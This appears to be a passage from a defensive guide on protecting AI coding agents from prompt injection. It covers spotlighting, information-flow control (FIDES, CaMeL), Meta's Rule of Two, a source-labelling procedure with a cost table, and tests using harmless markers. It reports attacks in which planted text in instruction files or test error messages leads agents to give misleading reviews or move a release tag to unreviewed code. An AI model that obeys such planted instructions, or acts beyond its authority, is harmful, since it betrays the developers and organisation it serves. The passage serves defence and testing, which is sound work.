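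Most of the people a company has reason to worry about in a private repository would pass the filter, including Dana's colleague in analytics and anyone who steals her account. To make the filter useful, the company would have to replace GitHub's labels with its own list of people who may instruct this agent, and treat integrations and mirrors as outside that list.

GitHub's checkout step normally saves the run's access token in the repository's Git settings, where an agent can read it. Adding one line to the workflow prevents this and didn't make any of the five tasks fail, so this is the easiest measure to recommend. It doesn't protect other secrets, such as the API key for the agent's model.

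Letting the agent advise but not merge stopped it from merging a bad change by itself. The table shows no benefit because the restriction didn't correct the agent's misleading reviews. How much the restriction helps depends on whether the person who merges reads the code or relies on the agent's review.

Removing hidden text is a simpler filter, and it ended all compliance in Nakibly and Babo's replay. It wouldn't have stopped the attacks through instruction files, though, because those work just as well when the text is visible.

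### Marking outside text, or tracking it

Spotlighting leaves the outside text in place and marks it. The software might put delimiters around a customer's email, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole passage. It then tells the model to treat marked text as information only. This adds little overhead, and the agent can still use what the customer wrote. But the model can still follow instructions in the marked text, and the software has to mark every source. Microsoft's Azure DevOps server marked wiki pages but not pull requests, and Manifold's attack exploited that gap.

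It also can't easily protect instruction files, because the agent is supposed to follow them. The model would have to spot a bad instruction among good ones that appear to come from the same author. *GitInject* cites a large public attack competition as evidence that models can't yet do this reliably.

With information-flow control, a small program separate from the model decides whether to allow an action. It compares the secrecy and integrity labels on each piece of data with the agent's own labels. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, explains that GitHub built its filter on this approach. The rules for reading and writing amount to Bell and LaPadula's secrecy model and Biba's integrity model, applied together.

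The comparing program needs no built-in knowledge of GitHub or Jira because a separate component, called a guard, labels the data from each system. A guard for Jira could therefore label a customer's words correctly only if the sync integration had recorded who wrote them.

GitHub's software records when an agent has read private data but doesn't yet stop the agent from publishing it. GitHub Next also acknowledges that the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories. Someone using a stolen maintainer account would get the maintainer's level.

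Two research designs go further. Microsoft's FIDES tracks labels through the agent's work and checks them before each action. It can also store an outside text under a name, so the main model handles only the name, and a second model with no tools can answer narrow questions about the text. In Google DeepMind's CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model with no tools extracts facts from the untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against the company's rules before acting. This is close to what Hardy wanted for his compiler, since each value keeps a record that limits what the system may do with it.

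Such designs suit tasks whose steps are clear in advance. If Dana asks for the status of the invoice named in a ticket, CaMeL can write its program before anything reads the ticket. But if she asks the agent to fix whatever the ticket describes, the steps depend on the customer's words, which the planning model isn't allowed to read. She would have to describe the fault herself or approve the steps along the way. Neither design can detect false claims by the customer, so a false invoice total will still reach the answer.

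Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a much simpler test that a company can apply without new software. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the following:

- untrustworthy input
- access to sensitive systems or private data
- the ability to change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should have a person supervising it. This rule is close to the lethal trifecta, but it also counts making changes, so it covers an agent that damages code without leaking any. Its protection depends heavily on what the company treats as untrustworthy. If the company assumes that everything in a private repository is safe, the rule would let an agent with access to the payments code and the right to push run unsupervised while it reads customers' emails.

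### A procedure for one agent

The company therefore needs to know who wrote the text the agent reads before it can apply any of these rules. It can follow these steps for each agent.

1. **List what the agent reads.** This includes tickets, comments, files, commit messages, instruction files, update notes, logs and whatever its MCP servers return. The agent's own record of tool calls is a better guide than anyone's memory of how they set it up.
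2. **Trace each source to the people who first wrote it.** If an account belongs to a program, the tracing has to continue into the system that the program copies from.
3. **Label each source.** People who may instruct this agent are at level 2 and everyone else is at level 1. A source with mixed or unknown authors gets the lowest level of anyone who can write there.
4. **Limit the run by its lowest label.** The company should remove credentials, tools and outgoing channels that it wouldn't give to the lowest-ranked author. Ticket comments count as an outgoing channel if an integration sends them to customers.
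5. **Test it with a harmless marker,** such as a made-up word planted in each source.

The limits in step 4 must be in place before the agent reads anything. A later limit can't undo a model's reading of a secret, and few current products can withdraw a permission during a run. In practice, a company therefore needs a separate agent, with fixed permissions, for each kind of text.

Suppose the illustrative company, with 3,000 members and 15 people who can push, authorises only those 15 to instruct its code-writing agent. The table shows what the company might allow the agent to do after it reads each source.

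| Source | First authors | Level | What the run may do | Work this costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets typed by the team | 15 developers | 2 | Push to a branch and run tests with test credentials | Developers must mark pasted text |
| Tickets from other employees | 2,985 members | 1 | Read this repository and propose a change, without secrets or internet access | Tests that need credentials wait for a developer |
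| Contractors' tickets | 12 contractors | 1, or 2 for contracted work | As for other employees, or as for the team on the contracted work | Someone must keep a list of what each contract covers |
| Synchronised tickets | 50,000 customers | 1 | Sort the ticket and draft a reply, without access to private code | A developer must restate a fault before an agent can trace it |
| Mirrored project | 400 upstream contributors | 1 until reviewed | Propose a change, without secrets or internet access | Someone must review each update for instructions as well as bugs |

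Employees and customers are both at level 1, but they need different limits because they can read different things. An employee with read access can already see the repository, so quoting its code in an answer reveals nothing new to them. A customer can't see the repository, and the integration might send an answer that quotes its code straight to their inbox.

A proposed change is acceptable at level 1 as long as it stays on its own branch. The company has to make sure, as Copilot does by default, that a push to the branch doesn't start a workflow with access to secrets. A developer who reviews and merges the change takes responsibility for it.

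Restating faults would be the most visible cost. Suppose 5% of the 100,000 tickets a year need a change to the code, and a developer spends five minutes on each, reading the raw text and describing the fault in their own words. That comes to

100,000 × 0.05 × 5 minutes ≈ 417 hours a year,

or about a quarter of one person's working time. Doing the same for every ticket would take more than 8,300 hours, so it makes sense to let a restricted agent sort the tickets first. The 5% and the five minutes are guesses, but a company could replace them with its own figures in an afternoon.

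The mirror might be the harder of the two cases to handle. Almost any programming task could lead the agent to a mirrored file, so without reviews nearly every run would lose its credentials. The company could block the agent from reading the mirror's documents and test data, and review only the code it needs, but the agent would then know less about how the library is supposed to work.

### Testing with a harmless marker

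The marker can test several things, which are best considered separately. If the made-up word appears in the agent's record of what it fetched, text from that source reaches the agent, regardless of how the model reacts. This check may well reveal a source that nobody listed.

The tester can then plant a request for something harmless, such as adding the word to a summary, and see whether the agent complies. A refusal is weak evidence. A real attacker would put more effort into the wording, and the number of runs matters as well. If an agent refuses in all n runs, the upper limit of the 95% interval used in *GitInject* is

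3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84),

which is 43% for five runs and still about 7% for fifty.

The permissions need a test that doesn't depend on fooling the model. A developer can tell the agent directly to open a dummy file in another repository or post the word to an outside address. If the limits work, the attempt fails even though the agent tries to comply.

The company should run these tests on its real setup, with dummy secrets. *GitInject* compared 69 live tests with the predictions of three simulators that researchers use to study agent security. Fourteen of the attacks worked on GitHub. One simulator missed ten of them and the other two missed all fourteen, mainly because they didn't reproduce details such as where the checkout step leaves its token. None of the three was designed for this kind of workflow.

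Test results also depend on which account launches the attack. In one attack the researchers tried, a pull request added a failing test whose error message contained instructions. An agent that repairs failed builds read the message and moved the project's release tag to a commit that nobody had reviewed. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account but never started from a stranger's fork, because GitHub then leaves out a detail that the workflow needs. The researchers dropped it from their results because it required push access and they were studying strangers. In the illustrative company, 15 people have push access, as does anyone who steals one of their accounts, so the company's tests should include this attack.

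Results like these go out of date quickly. During the research, the files that agents treat as instructions or tools expanded from Markdown to include custom commands and programs in other formats. A company that blocks instruction files by name would need to check its list and repeat the test whenever it updates the agent.
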